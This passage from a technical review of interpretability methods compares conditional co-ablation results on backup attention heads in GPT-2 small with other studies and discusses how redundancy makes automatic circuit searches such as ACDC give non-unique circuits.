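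The position of head 9.0 in the network explains its result. Two of the Name Mover Heads are in the same layer and the third is in the next one, so disabling them cannot change head 9.0's input or output. It can only change how later layers use that output. The same is true of head 9.7. Heads 10.10 and 10.1 come after two of the Name Mover Heads, so their outputs could have changed.

The two studies use different replacement values, which might explain the disagreement. *Conditional Co-Ablation* sets heads to zero by default, while Vaidvanathan and colleagues use values from a matched sentence about other people. A Name Mover Head set to zero writes nothing, but one given a value from the matched sentence writes another name, and later heads may react differently to the two changes. Conditional co-ablation still scored 0.961 with resampled values, which suggests that the replacement value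 doesn't fully explain the disagreement. However, that test drew one value per head from a random position in a random prompt and used it everywhere, so it did not reproduce the matched replacement.

The outcome measure is at least as plausible an explanation. Conditional co-ablation scores changes across the whole vocabulary, and less than 1% of each backup head's effect lies along the difference between the two names. A head could therefore become more important for the overall output without gaining influence over the choice between "Mary" and "John". Some such difference must exist, because if three of the eight backups had gained nothing on the score and landed in the middle of the ranking, the AUC could hardly have exceeded about 0.81.

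The two studies agree better when both use the logit difference. The average effect of a backup head rises from 0.046 to 0.102 in *Conditional Co-Ablation* and from 0.056 to 0.189 in the table above. The group gains influence, but the average does not show which heads are responsible. Head 11.2 alone accounts for more than half of the rise in the table. Nobody has run both procedures while changing only one of these choices at a time, so the disagreement about individual heads remains unresolved.

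### Tests on other models

No other model has a documented list of backup heads, so for eight more models *Conditional Co-Ablation* measures how much damage removing the selected heads does. The models continued random sequences of tokens that had already appeared once, a task that induction heads perform. The known set was each model's four strongest induction heads. Removing it along with ten heads chosen by conditional co-ablation did 1.9 to 22.5 times as much total damage as removing it along with ten random heads.

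Conditional co-ablation compares less favourably with stronger baselines than with random heads. Ablating the heads with the largest single-ablation effects did more damage in three of the eight models. Averaged over model families, the ratio was 6.70 for conditional co-ablation and 6.86 for the best gradient-based score, which is computed only from the intact model. The results show that the method finds important heads outside GPT-2 small, but not that it finds heads that simpler methods miss.

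A second test covered four known sets in GPT-2 small, with three prompt formats for each. To measure how much each head repairs, the experimenters removed the known set, froze that head, and recorded the further loss. The rank correlation between this measurement and the ranking was positive in 11 of 12 cases but averaged only 0.12.

### Too many sets, and larger disturbances

Conditional co-ablation avoids searching through combinations because the experimenter supplies the first set. Without a known first set, an exhaustive search is feasible only for small groups. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads, 487,344 sets of three, and about 2 × 10⁴³ possible sets in total. Mueller suggests a greedy search, which adds the best remaining component at each step. But this search needs a first component with a visible effect, and two perfectly redundant components show no effect when ablated individually.

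Ablating a larger set of components also disturbs the model more. *Conditional Co-Ablation* measures this disturbance as the KL divergence between the model's predictions on unrelated text with and without each joint ablation. Each row below gives the result of ablating the three Name Mover Heads and eight other heads.

| Eight other heads | Change on unrelated text | Accuracy on the task |
|---|---|---|
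| Documented backups | 0.09 | 71% |
| Top eight by conditional co-ablation | 0.14 | 78% |
| Next eight in the same ranking | 0.86 | 55% |
| Top eight by the best gradient-based score | 0.47 | 18% |

The gradient-based set damages the task by far the most but contains none of the documented backups. A large joint effect is therefore poor evidence that the set is the right one, and controls of the same size on unrelated text matter more here than for single patches.

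*Conditional Co-Ablation* tests its selected heads by how closely ablating them reproduces the effect of removing the documented backups, and describes the match as close. The match is close on the whole output distribution, where the difference is 0.17, against 0.47 for random heads. On the logit difference, the two ablations still differ by 0.99 on average, against 1.24 for random heads. That is a modest improvement, given that removing the documented backups lowers the logit difference by only 1.30.

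### Several circuits for one behaviour

Redundancy can also make the result of a circuit search arbitrary. ACDC, a widely used automatic method, goes through the connections between components and deletes each one whose removal barely changes the output. Suppose two connections each suffice for the behaviour. Removing the first one tested does nothing, so ACDC deletes it. The second is now essential and stays. If ACDC had tested them in the opposite order, it would have kept the other one. Either circuit reproduces the behaviour but omits a connection that also suffices for it.

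Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, measured how much such circuits vary. The models had to copy a sequence of arbitrary tokens, for example by predicting "D" after "A B C D … A B C". The researchers divided the vocabulary into four bands by token frequency in the training data and added a fifth condition with a natural mix. They ran ACDC three times per condition on each of five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

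The circuits differed between bands, and those for rare tokens were larger. But connections found in only one band also helped on the others, and swapping internal representations between bands made no difference. A researcher who compared only the circuits' structure could therefore wrongly conclude that the model processes rare and common tokens by different mechanisms. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this phantom specialization. Repeated runs on the same band also produced different circuits that did the same computation.

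To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to either copy from the prompt or answer from memory, depending on a cue. In six models where direct ablations had confirmed that copying and answering from memory used different components, the same procedure detected differences in both structure and function. In the Pythia models, the procedure could have missed accuracy differences smaller than about 1 to 3 percentage points, and they did not test for specialization at particular token positions or in features within a component.

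The scoring method can hide all this. A circuit is a set of connections, but many studies test it with every outgoing connection of each of its components kept. In Bayat Makou and colleagues' experiments, this raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points, because the extra connections produced much of the measured accuracy. With so many connections kept, almost any two circuits look equally good.

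In every model above 70 million parameters, the connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance, so the circuits differed mostly in parts that the task hardly needed. Yavuz's riddles are a stronger case of non-uniqueness, because two groups of neurons with no overlap could each switch the answer. Yavuz also cites a very small, faithful circuit that Chen and colleagues found in a large language model. No single connection in that circuit is indispensable.

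Joshi and colleagues' argument about single patches therefore also applies to sets. Even if a set of components is sufficient for a behaviour, the model may not need that set, and other sets may also be sufficient. A completeness test that removes only one chosen group does not rule out these possibilities. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, when the Name Mover Heads were removed, the response of the circuit without backups differed from the full model's by 0.47. Adding the eight heads with the largest effects after that removal reduced the difference to 0.18, compared with 0.30 for the documented circuit, even though only one of those eight heads is a documented backup.

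Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend running the search several times and keeping the connections that appear in most runs. This removes chance results of a single run, but not biases built into the algorithm. If ACDC always deletes the same one of two redundant connections, the other will look stable and the deleted one will never appear.
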